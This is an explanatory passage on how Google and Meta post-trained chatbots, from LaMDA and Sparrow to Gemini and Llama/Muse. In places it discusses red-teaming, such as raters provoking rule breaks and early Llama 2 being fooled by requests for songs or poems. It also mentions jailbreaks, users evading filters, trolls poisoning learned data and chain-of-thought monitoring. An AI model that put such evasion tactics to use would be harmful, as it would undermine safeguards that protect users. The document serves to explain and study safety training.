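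When a user writes something, LaMDA produces several candidate replies and drops any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

score = 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate that crowdworkers would give the reply that label. Suppose a child asks about the moon landing. "Wow, good question!" might get 0.95, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 3.15. A reply about two astronauts who landed in a craft called Eagle might get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, for a score of 4.3, so LaMDA would send that one. (These numbers are only illustrations.) But a reply that named the wrong astronauts could score just as well, because none of the three qualities depends on whether the reply is true.

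Google also used the ratings to choose training data. LaMDA's classifiers scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training text, and Google fine-tuned the model on the best 800,000. The fine-tuning was supervised, with no reinforcement learning.

### The research loop

To deal with false replies, Google gave LaMDA a search system, a calculator and a translator. To show the model how to use these tools, crowdworkers read its replies, picked out claims that needed checking, ran searches and rewrote the replies to match what they found, adding web addresses where appropriate. Google collected about 40,000 turns of dialogue this way and had people label another 9,000 according to whether the model had searched or revised correctly.

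Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate the result with a conversation about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's first draft, which users wouldn't normally see, praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That is doubtful, because Gascoigne didn't have a solo exhibition until the early 1970s, more than 50 years after Miró's career began. The model then sent a query with both names to the search system. The first passage it got back was about Gascoigne's late start as an artist and didn't mention Miró. LaMDA repeated the query and got the second search result, which was about her Japanese flower arranging. It dropped the claim about Miró and told the user about the flower arranging instead, with a link.

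The first word of each output from the model shows whether the text is meant for the tools or the user. The software runs any query meant for the tools and returns the result to the model, and the loop ends when the model produces text for the user. Google capped the number of queries, at four in this example, so the loop couldn't run forever.

LaMDA writes a response first and then checks it, whereas the system that Lewis and colleagues had built at Facebook retrieved information before writing. Thoppilan and colleagues chose this order so that they could train the model to ground its claims without losing the safety and quality gains from other fine-tuning. But the model has to identify which of its claims need checking, and searching doesn't guarantee a correction because the model may misinterpret what it finds.

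### What fine-tuning added to scale

Google tested each model size with and without fine-tuning to see what size alone achieved. Larger base models gave more sensible, specific and interesting replies, and their claims were more often supported by sources, perhaps because they had memorised more facts. They were hardly any safer, since they were still trained to imitate text that included unsafe material.

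Fine-tuning improved all of these measures at every model size. The largest fine-tuned model gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time, and Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that a base model might have to be several orders of magnitude bigger to match it. Sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world, and it cited a source in 65% of the replies that needed one. The labelled data used for fine-tuning amounted to less than 0.001% of the original training data, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that a little post-training can improve a model more than making it much larger.

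Google also compared the base and fine-tuned models in two roles, giving both the same opening messages. In one role, the model pretended to be Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain. Crowdworkers found 65% of the fine-tuned model's messages helpful, compared with 18% of the base model's. When someone asked the base model how tall it was, it replied that the person was probably unworthy of such information. In the other role, the model recommended music, and the figures were 57% and 31%. The base models stayed in character nearly as well as the fine-tuned ones, so this short prompt was enough to set the role but not to make the replies helpful.

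Grounding was still unreliable. When playing Mount Everest, LaMDA gave unsupported facts in about 30% of its responses. It also remained far behind crowdworkers who could use the search tools at grounding its answers. Thoppilan and colleagues said these crowdworkers might be a weak baseline because they had little training and no incentive to write excellent replies, which makes the model's shortfall more serious. Progress on grounding was also limited to simple questions of fact.

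### Sparrow: one rule at a time

LaMDA combined all its safety objectives into one score, so Google couldn't easily give one objective more weight than another. DeepMind took a more detailed approach with Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights, and gave it a handwritten prompt that demonstrated good behaviour in a conversation. In some tasks, raters then chose the best of several ways to continue a conversation. In others, they received one of Sparrow's rules, such as the ban on financial advice, and tried to make the model break it.

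Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules worked better than asking people to look for harm in general. Raters' agreement was 0.53 when they judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged general harmfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Classifiers that took the rule as an input also detected violations better than a general safety classifier trained on the same data. But when people tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained problems that no specific harm rule covered.

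DeepMind trained two sorts of reward model. The preference model scored a reply by how much raters would like it, and the rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. To answer a question, Sparrow wrote four replies without searching. It also wrote two search queries, took two results from Google Search for each, and wrote one reply from each result. That made eight candidates, which it ranked by

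score = σ(r − r̄) · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and qᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The function σ is the one OpenAI used to turn a difference between scores into a probability.

The second factor is a geometric mean over all the rules, so a likely violation of one rule can lower it only slightly. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a reply scores 1 point above average on preference but has a 90% chance of breaking one rule, with no risk on the others. Its score is 0.73 × 0.1^(1/23) ≈ 0.66. A reply that breaks no rules but is only half a point above average scores 0.62, so Sparrow would send the one that probably breaks a rule. LaMDA's threshold avoids this by rejecting any reply that falls below it, however appealing, but it also discards good replies when the classifier is wrong.

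DeepMind also used both reward models for reinforcement learning. Sparrow generated both the user's and the assistant's turns, so it could train on conversations that no person had written. When the researchers trained only for preference, people liked the replies more but could make the model break rules more often. Adding training on rules and hostile questions reduced the violations, and people still strongly preferred the model to the version with only a prompt.

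### What Sparrow's evidence could support

Raters saw each Sparrow answer next to the passage it drew on, so they could check a claim without doing their own research. For the best version, they judged 78% of the answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence. Sparrow's decisions about whether a question needed evidence also matched the raters' judgments more than 90% of the time.

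Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that a supported answer can still be wrong, so some of them fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow. They rated about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. The test was small, the researchers were rating their own system, and nobody was trying to make it give wrong answers. The researchers said it wasn't hard to find wrong answers if one looked for them.

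When people tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. That rate is low for a research system, but some users of a public chatbot will keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who made 12 attempts would have a 63% chance of causing at least one violation.

Sparrow also showed that search can make a model less safe. DeepMind's training didn't reduce violations of the rules on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and subtle slights. One likely reason was that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to back up medical claims or stereotyped opinions, and DeepMind hadn't blocked forums. DeepMind had also collected less data on these rules because it wanted to protect raters from distressing material.

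Other harms appear only across many replies, so a model can become more biased even if each reply follows the rule against stereotypes. On a set of ambiguous questions about people from different groups, reinforcement learning raised the average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 1 would mean always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seemed to come from the model saying "I don't know" less often.

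### Why neither system had a wide release

Both teams presented their systems as research. Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA as a "recipe" that might eventually lead to versions ready for particular products. They wrote their safety objectives for American society and warned against treating them as universal. Glaese and colleagues said Sparrow's rules needed to be substantially expanded and refined before anyone used them in the real world.

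In August 2022, Google began inviting small groups in the United States to try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which offered a few narrow demonstrations. In one, the model was limited to talking about dogs. This let Google learn from outsiders while limiting what could go wrong, but Google couldn't see how people would use a general assistant for tasks they chose themselves.

DeepMind was cautious too. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, told Time magazine in January 2023 that the company was considering a private test of Sparrow later that year. Before then, he wanted to develop features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources.

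### The response to ChatGPT

The New York Times reported in December 2022 that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red" and move teams onto AI products. The same month, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company had more reputational risk than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively.

On 6 February 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced Bard, a chatbot running on a lightweight version of LaMDA. Google gave it to trusted testers first. In Google's advertisement, Bard suggested discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. It said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, but astronomers had photographed one in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion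 in market value that day. Investors may also have been reacting to the AI-assisted search engine Microsoft had unveiled the day before.

Bard's mistake was the kind that LaMDA's research loop was supposed to catch. It shows that Google's staff hadn't checked a simple claim in the company's publicity, though one error can't show how well Bard worked in general.

Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, through a waiting list. Bard showed several drafts of an answer and had a "Google it" button that suggested related searches. In September, Google changed the button to check individual statements. When a user pressed it, Google highlighted a statement in green if it found similar content on the web, and in orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. This made checking easier, but users had to ask for it. It also happened after they had read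 the answer, whereas LaMDA's loop tried to correct the draft before they saw it.

In April 2023 Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the research group behind much of its work on language models, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The two groups had been building separate chatbots with overlapping methods, and the new organisation would build one family of models, Gemini.

### Did caution cost Google its lead?

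There is good evidence that Google could have released a chatbot earlier. It published a paper on LaMDA ten months before ChatGPT appeared, and two of the model's main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had already left the company by then. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that they had pushed for a public demonstration and that executives had refused, at least once because the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. ChatGPT then became very popular even though it also made things up, so the public evidently didn't insist on the reliability that Google wanted.

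But LaMDA might not have had the same success. Google had trained it to hold sensible and interesting conversations and had measured its helpfulness in only two narrow roles, whereas OpenAI had trained its models on the tasks that customers brought. Skill at conversation may not carry over to drafting a letter or fixing a program. Google replaced LaMDA with a newer model, PaLM 2, within months of launching Bard, which suggests that LaMDA wasn't competitive even after the extra work.

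Google probably missed the chance to define the product and to learn early from millions of users because of its caution. There is much less support for the claim that it had a finished rival to ChatGPT and simply held it back. LaMDA's test results supported more work before a wide release, at least for a company people relied on for facts. Google could also recover any technical lead it lost. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave Google's new model the same overall score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026.

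### Gemini's post-training

With Gemini, released in December 2023, Google adopted the sequence that OpenAI had made familiar: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It still emphasized factual reliability, which *Gemini* (2023) divided into three goals. The model should avoid inventing facts when it answers from its weights, stay faithful to a document when a user supplies one and asks for an answer based on it, and acknowledge when a question has no answer.

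Google compared a version of Gemini Pro that had been through this training with one that hadn't. When it had no source to work from, the trained version answered 3.8% of factual questions inaccurately. It recognised 69% of the unanswerable prompts in the test, while the untrained version recognised none. When it was given a source, 60% of its answers were fully attributable to that source, a share about one and a half times that of the untrained version. The measure is strict, since a single unsupported detail fails an answer, but the trained model still often added details that weren't in the document it was given.

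These results are useful because they separate problems that a single accuracy score would combine. For example, training a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer can reduce invented facts without improving its document summaries.

Later work at Google DeepMind raised a question about which stage of training makes Gemini safe. A team gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's own training mixture, and compared them with the released models, which had also gone through all the other stages. The two groups behaved very similarly on tests of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals, cheating at programming tasks and difficult ethical choices. The team had expected reinforcement learning to matter more.

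This was an informal result, and the team warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. Readers also raised two good objections. Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak, in which case removing it would make little difference. And if some of the fine-tuning examples came from a model that had already had other training, supervised learning could be passing on the effects of that training. Still, the example answers seem to account for most of the effect of training in these two models, as they did in LaMDA.

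### What Google still discloses

Thoppilan and colleagues reported how many conversations Google collected, how people labelled them and how LaMDA weighted the labels. Google says much less about how it trains its current models. The main public document for each is a model card, a short summary of how the company built and tested the model.

Google has sometimes published even this summary late. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google said it had tested the model before release and would publish the documents. The card was six pages long, and Fortune quoted an AI governance expert calling its safety information "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments. It later published a longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with sections on safety training, automated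 attacks on the model, privacy and external testing.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and human-preference data for post-training. It names supervised fine-tuning and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures. A critic is presumably another model that scores answers, but Google doesn't explain the term. It also doesn't give the amount of data, the instructions to raters or the weight of each reward. Google used the same sentence about post-training data in a summary dated July 2026. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that the company withheld further details of its public training data for "security reasons".

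The safety results in the Gemini 3 Pro card are also hard to interpret. Google gives them as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as −10.4% for text safety, which appears to be an improvement. The card doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how often either model produced forbidden content. Google had revised the tests, so the results aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. The results cover content policies, the tone of refusals and unjustified refusals, but include no equivalent of LaMDA's scores for groundedness and citation.

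Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced on 30 September 2026. The blogger thezvi counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The additional pages deal mostly with dangerous abilities, monitoring and the risk of losing control of a model. Google gives few details of the training methods, which are still the familiar filtered data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does say that it avoids training Argon directly against the systems that monitor its chain of thought, for much the same reason OpenAI gave for hiding the reasoning from its graders. According to thezvi, Argon's rate of hallucination (invented information) fell by more than two thirds, but Google sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

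Independent testing provides some support for the improvement. Engadget reported that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon, the lowest among leading models, and 54% for GPT-6 Astra. Such rates depend on the questions and on how a test scores responses such as "I don't know", so they don't mean that 15% of Argon's everyday answers are false.

### Guarded releases in 2026

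Google still puts safeguards outside the model as well as in its training. Google (2026) describes safety filters, and extra instructions that the system adds in certain situations. LaMDA's filter did a similar job, but it used LaMDA's ratings of its own replies.

Google has also returned to gradual releases, now mainly because it fears capable models could help attackers. It released Argon first to trusted cybersecurity partners and planned to offer it next to paying customers and then more widely, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model to hunt security*. Google said it would use early testers' feedback to improve the safeguards. Anthropic faced a similar dilemma over its Mythos models, so Google's caution is no longer unusual.

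Google planned the same sort of release for Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at the end of October. In Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026), the company reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests, and that it checks sources for discrepancies before acting on unclear instructions. Outsiders had little information for checking those claims. In late November, the index at Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed a card for Argon but not for Carbon.

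## Meta: open weights and a published recipe

Meta has let people download the weights of many of its models, so they can run the models on their own machines, look for faults and train them further. People who use ChatGPT or Gemini send text to a company's computers and see only the reply. Touvron and colleagues argued that releasing models openly makes AI safer, because academics, civil society groups, policymakers and other companies can study the risks and work on them. They complained that the training behind closed assistants is often hard to see or reproduce, which holds back alignment research. They also expected open models to help small businesses, which could download a model instead of paying to train one.

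Once someone else runs the model, Meta can't watch the conversations or block a bad reply. So it came to treat safety as depending partly on the software that each developer sets up around the model. Meta had already built such software for one of its own chatbots.

### BlenderBot 3: learning from the public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that paid crowdworkers are expensive and may not ask for the same things as real users. The researchers put the chatbot on a public website, collected people's reactions and planned to publish the conversations of users who agreed.

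The largest version had 175 billion weights. For each message, the model first decided whether to search the web and whether to consult its notes from earlier in the conversation. If it searched, it wrote a query, copied a relevant passage from the results, and wrote a reply with that passage in its input. Meta trained it to copy the passage word for word so that it had less opportunity to make things up.

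People compared BlenderBot 3's answers about recent news with InstructGPT's. They found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of cases and more specific in 76%, but rated the two about equally truthful and InstructGPT slightly more sensible. InstructGPT often replied that it hadn't heard anything about the topic lately, which is unhelpful but not false. BlenderBot 3 gave details from its search results, and some of those were wrong or out of date.

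Meta had trained safe behaviour into the previous BlenderBot model itself. This time it added a separate classifier, because its tests suggested that this was safer and just as engaging. The classifier checked the user's message and the model's draft reply, and if either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

Users marked 0.16% of the largest model's 9,197 messages, or about 15, as rude or inappropriate. That is a low rate, but users gave feedback of any kind on only about 7% of messages, so they may have left other bad ones unmarked.

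A chatbot that learns from the public can also learn from people who want to spoil it. Crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages bad, and 42% of those were rude or inappropriate. In a separate experiment, Meta's researchers trained a model on data in which half the users were trolls. The error rate was 31% with ordinary training, and fell to 12% when the researchers removed data based on each user's whole record as well as the individual message.

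Meta let anyone download the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3. It offered the largest only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories.

### Galactica and LLaMA

On 15 November 2022, Meta put a public demonstration of its Galactica model online. *Galactica* (2022) describes a model of up to 120 billion weights that Meta trained on a curated collection of scientific knowledge instead of text from across the web. The model scored 20.4% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for a Google model more than four times its size. But scientists who tried the demonstration soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense with invented references. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

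Galactica's failure shows that training a model on reliable text isn't enough to make it reliable. A model trained on thousands of real papers learns to imitate their style, and it can present a false claim in that style as easily as a true one. ChatGPT also invented references, but people were more forgiving of it, perhaps because Meta had promoted Galactica specifically as a tool for science. Researchers could still download Galactica's weights after Meta removed the demonstration.

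In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a set of base models with up to 65 billion weights. According to *LLaMA* (2023), the version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3 despite being less than a tenth of its size, and Meta had trained all the models on publicly available data. Meta hoped that giving researchers access would help them make language models more robust and reduce toxicity and bias. It approved applicants case by case, and the licence banned commercial use.

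The restriction lasted about a week. In early March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and after that anyone could get them without Meta's approval. Outsiders soon turned LLaMA into assistants. A Stanford team spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, fine-tuning the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples that it had generated with an OpenAI model. Another group made Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Both projects support Meta's claim that outsiders would build on its work.

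### Llama 2: choosing the example answers

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it stopped trying to limit access to researchers alone. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) contrasts LLaMA's non-commercial licence with Llama 2's commercial one, which Meta introduced to encourage collaboration and new applications. Meta published base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, along with versions it had trained for conversation, called Llama 2-Chat. It held back a version with 34 billion weights because it hadn't had time to red-team it enough.

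Touvron and colleagues described the training in much more detail than OpenAI had for ChatGPT. They began supervised fine-tuning with public collections of instructions and answers, but found many of these too uniform and too poor in quality. They set aside millions of such examples and paid for new ones, and the results improved. After 27,540 examples they stopped, having concluded that tens of thousands of good ones were enough. (LIMA, another study from 2023, found that even fewer could work.)

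Meta's researchers then checked 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotators' answers with the model's. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good, so Meta shifted more of its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

### More than a million comparisons

Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and picked the better one, rating it significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way in 14 weekly batches. Each batch used answers from Meta's latest models, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the chatbot starts writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

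As the models improved, choosing between two answers became harder because both were good. In later batches, annotators rated one answer only "negligibly better" in a growing share of pairs.

Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Both reward models started from a version of the chat model, so they had the same knowledge as the model they were scoring. A reward model without that knowledge might give a high score to an invented fact.

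Meta used the same loss as OpenAI had for InstructGPT but added a margin, m, which depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer y_c to the rejected answer y_r:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

In the earlier example of two answers about the moon landing, the plain one scored 1.2 and the dense one 0.2, which gave a loss of 0.31. Meta tried two sets of margins. In the smaller set, m is 1 if the annotator called the plain answer significantly better, so the loss rises to −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69 and training pushes the scores further apart. If the annotator saw almost no difference, m is 0 and the loss stays at 0.31.

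The margin improved accuracy only slightly. The larger set of margins raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs, and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average. Accuracy depended far more on how strongly annotators preferred one answer. The final safety model agreed with them on 94.3% of safety comparisons where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55.3% where the difference was negligible, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

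### One answer, two scores

Reinforcement learning needs a single score, so Meta had to decide which of the two to use. Its staff had tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. With R_s for the safety score and R_h for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the rule is

R(x, y) = R_s(x, y) if x has a safety tag or R_s(x, y) < 0.15
R(x, y) = R_h(x, y) otherwise

In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Meta therefore had to rely heavily on the tags.

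In one of Meta's own examples, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how the masterminds set it up. The answer explains the steps, including forged documents and payments to early investors, and ends by warning that such schemes are illegal. The answer scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety.

Meta considered the answer unsafe, though a reader could find most of it in an encyclopaedia. If the prompt has a tag, the answer gets 0.21. Without a tag it gets 0.98, because 0.21 is just above the threshold. Meta then converted each score p to log(p / (1 − p)), which gives −1.32 with the tag and 3.89 without it, and rescaled the results. It also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model, as OpenAI had done. So training would probably discourage this answer when the prompt has a tag and strongly encourage it when it doesn't.

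Under Sparrow's formula, an appealing reply could make up for a likely violation. Meta's rule prevents this for tagged prompts by ignoring helpfulness. That protects against dangerous answers that people like, but it also means that refusals aren't penalized for being unhelpful.

### Picking the best answer, then reinforcement learning

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with human feedback. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned both the largest model and the smaller ones on the chosen answers. Because this selection happened during training, the finished model needed to write only one answer to each question. Sparrow instead ranked several candidates each time a user asked a question.

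This process sometimes damaged skills the model already had. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing poems that rhyme. Meta had been training each version only on answers from the one before. It fixed the problem by including the best answers from all previous versions.

Meta later applied PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI had used, to the model that rejection sampling had produced. Rejection sampling generates many answers from a fixed model before updating it, whereas PPO updates the model continually and uses one answer per prompt.

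Many of the researchers at first preferred demonstrations to reinforcement learning, which had a reputation for instability, but they changed their minds. A model trained on demonstrations learns from the careless ones as well as the good ones, and it can't easily become a better writer than the best annotator. People can still tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't have written either. This argument for comparisons is persuasive in tasks such as writing, but weaker where an annotator can't recognise a mistake.

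### Remembering instructions

A developer who downloads a chat model can control it most easily with a system prompt, such as an instruction to act as Napoleon. Early versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to stop following such instructions after a few turns. Meta addressed this with Ghost Attention, a way of preparing training data.

The researchers took a conversation and attached the instruction to every user message, so that the model wrote replies that followed it. They then deleted the instruction from every message except the first and fine-tuned the model on the replies, which taught it to keep following the instruction without reminders. They excluded the earlier replies from the loss because those might not have followed the instruction.

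In a human evaluation, the model without Ghost Attention referred correctly to its assigned characteristics every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With Ghost Attention, it was correct every time up to turn 20, where the test ended. The evaluation covered only hobbies and public figures. Meta also showed the model sticking to a kind of instruction it hadn't trained on, to always answer in haiku, but a few successful examples don't establish how reliably it could do this.

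### Safety prompts that disappear

For safety, Meta used context distillation, which Askell and colleagues had introduced at Anthropic. Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting safer answer to the prompt alone.

Meta also tried instructions tailored to each category of risk. In one example, the model was asked for a silly guide to convincing someone that the moon landing was faked. Given a general safety prompt, it refused, said that the landing wasn't faked and recommended relying on scientific evidence. Given a misinformation template with instructions to refute the claim and provide evidence, it refused and recommended fact-checking. Touvron and colleagues considered the second answer more relevant, but it never mentions the moon landing, and neither answer gives any evidence that the landing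 happened.

The safety reward model gave higher scores on average to answers written with the templates. But adding a safety prompt could make a good answer vague and preachy. Meta therefore used context distillation only on hostile prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, also red-teamed the models. Early versions were easy to fool with a request for a song or a poem. Over several rounds, the number of prompts each person found per hour that produced a violation in the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

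### How good was Llama 2-Chat?

For the main evaluation, three people compared each pair of answers to about 4,000 prompts. They preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called it a tie 31.5% of the time.

Meta cautioned that the prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks, that people rated only the last reply in a conversation, and that another set of prompts might have given a different result. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was towards the low end when the two models were as close as these.

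The system prompt also affected the results. Meta had given both models its own system prompt, which asks for helpful, respectful and honest answers. When ChatGPT had no system prompt, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose to 44%. The evaluation supports Meta's claim that the models were roughly equal in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't extend to programming, where the largest Llama 2 base model solved 29.9% of the problems in a standard test and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%.

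To test safety, raters checked answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts for violations of content standards that Meta had written. Llama 2-Chat did as well as its rivals or better, but Meta warned that the standards probably favoured its own models. A model can also have a low violation rate without being helpful. Falcon, an open model from another developer, had a rate below 5%, much like one of the Llama 2-Chat models, but its answers were often only a sentence or two long.

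Meta hadn't removed toxic text from the base model's training data. It wanted the base model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it worried that filters might delete text about some groups of people. On a standard test, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the chat version 0.01%. Meta published both and told developers to use the base model only after substantial safety training.

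Meta published its method but not its 1.4 million comparisons or its reward models, so another laboratory following the method would have to pay for its own comparisons. For a company that couldn't afford to do so, the finished weights were more useful than the published method.

### Llama Guard: a filter that developers can change

In December 2023, Meta released a separate filter for developers to use with a chat model. *Llama Guard* (2023) describes a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that Meta fine-tuned to classify text. The model takes a list of risk categories and either the user's message or the assistant's reply, then labels the text safe or unsafe and identifies any categories that apply.

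A developer can change Llama Guard's categories by editing the list in the prompt. For example, a bank might add a category for unlicensed investment advice, while a service for crime novelists might allow descriptions of violence. OpenAI's Moderation API also checks text, but OpenAI sets the categories. Developers can also retrain Llama Guard, because Meta published its weights.

Meta reported that Llama Guard performed at least as well as existing moderation tools on two public sets of examples, one of which came from OpenAI. These results don't show how well Llama Guard works against people who know about the filter and try to get round it. A developer who wants an unfiltered model can also leave Llama Guard out.

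### Llama 3: preferences without PPO

Meta simplified the training for Llama 3, whose largest version, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a reward model still picked the best of several answers, and Meta fine-tuned on the winners and other data, much of which models had written. But it replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Stanford researchers that adjusts the language model using the comparisons themselves. The loss is

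loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability the model gave it before this stage. Meta set β to 0.1. At the start the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the chosen answer ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The comparison with π_ref replaces the separate penalty for drifting.

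DPO is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to PPO, because the model doesn't have to write new answers during training and no reward model has to score them. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, notes that Meta had also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better.

But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a model can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Meta added a term to keep the chosen answers probable. It also ran the process in rounds, using mostly comparisons between answers from the best recent models, for the same reason it had collected new comparisons every week for Llama 2.

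### Llama 4, Muse and a change of course

Meta was already making exceptions to its openness in 2024. In June, Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024) repeated the case for open research and announced Chameleon, a family of models that can read and produce both text and images. But the version Meta released to the public could only produce text. The Hindu's *Meta announces launch of 4 new AI models for multi-modal, multi-media results* quoted Meta's explanation that "risks remain" and that it wasn't releasing the image generator.

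In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth, as a teacher for the others. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* also reported Mark Zuckerberg's statement that people had downloaded Llama a billion times. Meta's announcement outlined the training that followed the base model: light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta didn't publish a paper like those for Llama 2 and Llama 3, so outsiders learned much less about how it had shaped the models' behaviour.

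When Meta launched Muse Spark, its next major language model, in April 2026, it too withheld the weights, citing safety concerns. In July it added Muse Image and Muse Video. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* predicted that the Muse family would replace Llama and described the change as a pivot to proprietary models.

Meta partly reversed that decision on 10 August. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark within weeks. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) says that the model has 30 billion weights and that Meta distilled it from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate a larger model. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer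 Simon Willison welcomed the model's standard Apache 2.0 licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reported that Meta had given the model extra safety training, because people can modify an open model and run it themselves, and that the model had met release criteria based on Meta's own safety framework.

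| Model | Date | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | Anyone for the smaller versions, approved researchers for the largest |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers, until the leak |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Nobody outside Meta |
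| Muse Image and Muse Video | July 2026 | Nobody outside Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Anyone |

Meta therefore still releases open weights, but its best language model went several months without them, and Meta does not release weights for everything it makes. It has moved further away from publishing its recipe than from releasing weights.

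### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to Meta's approach is that publishing weights is irreversible. Meta can release a better Llama, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have, whereas OpenAI could update ChatGPT for everyone when users found ways to jailbreak it. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak and criticised Meta for doing too little to prevent misuse.

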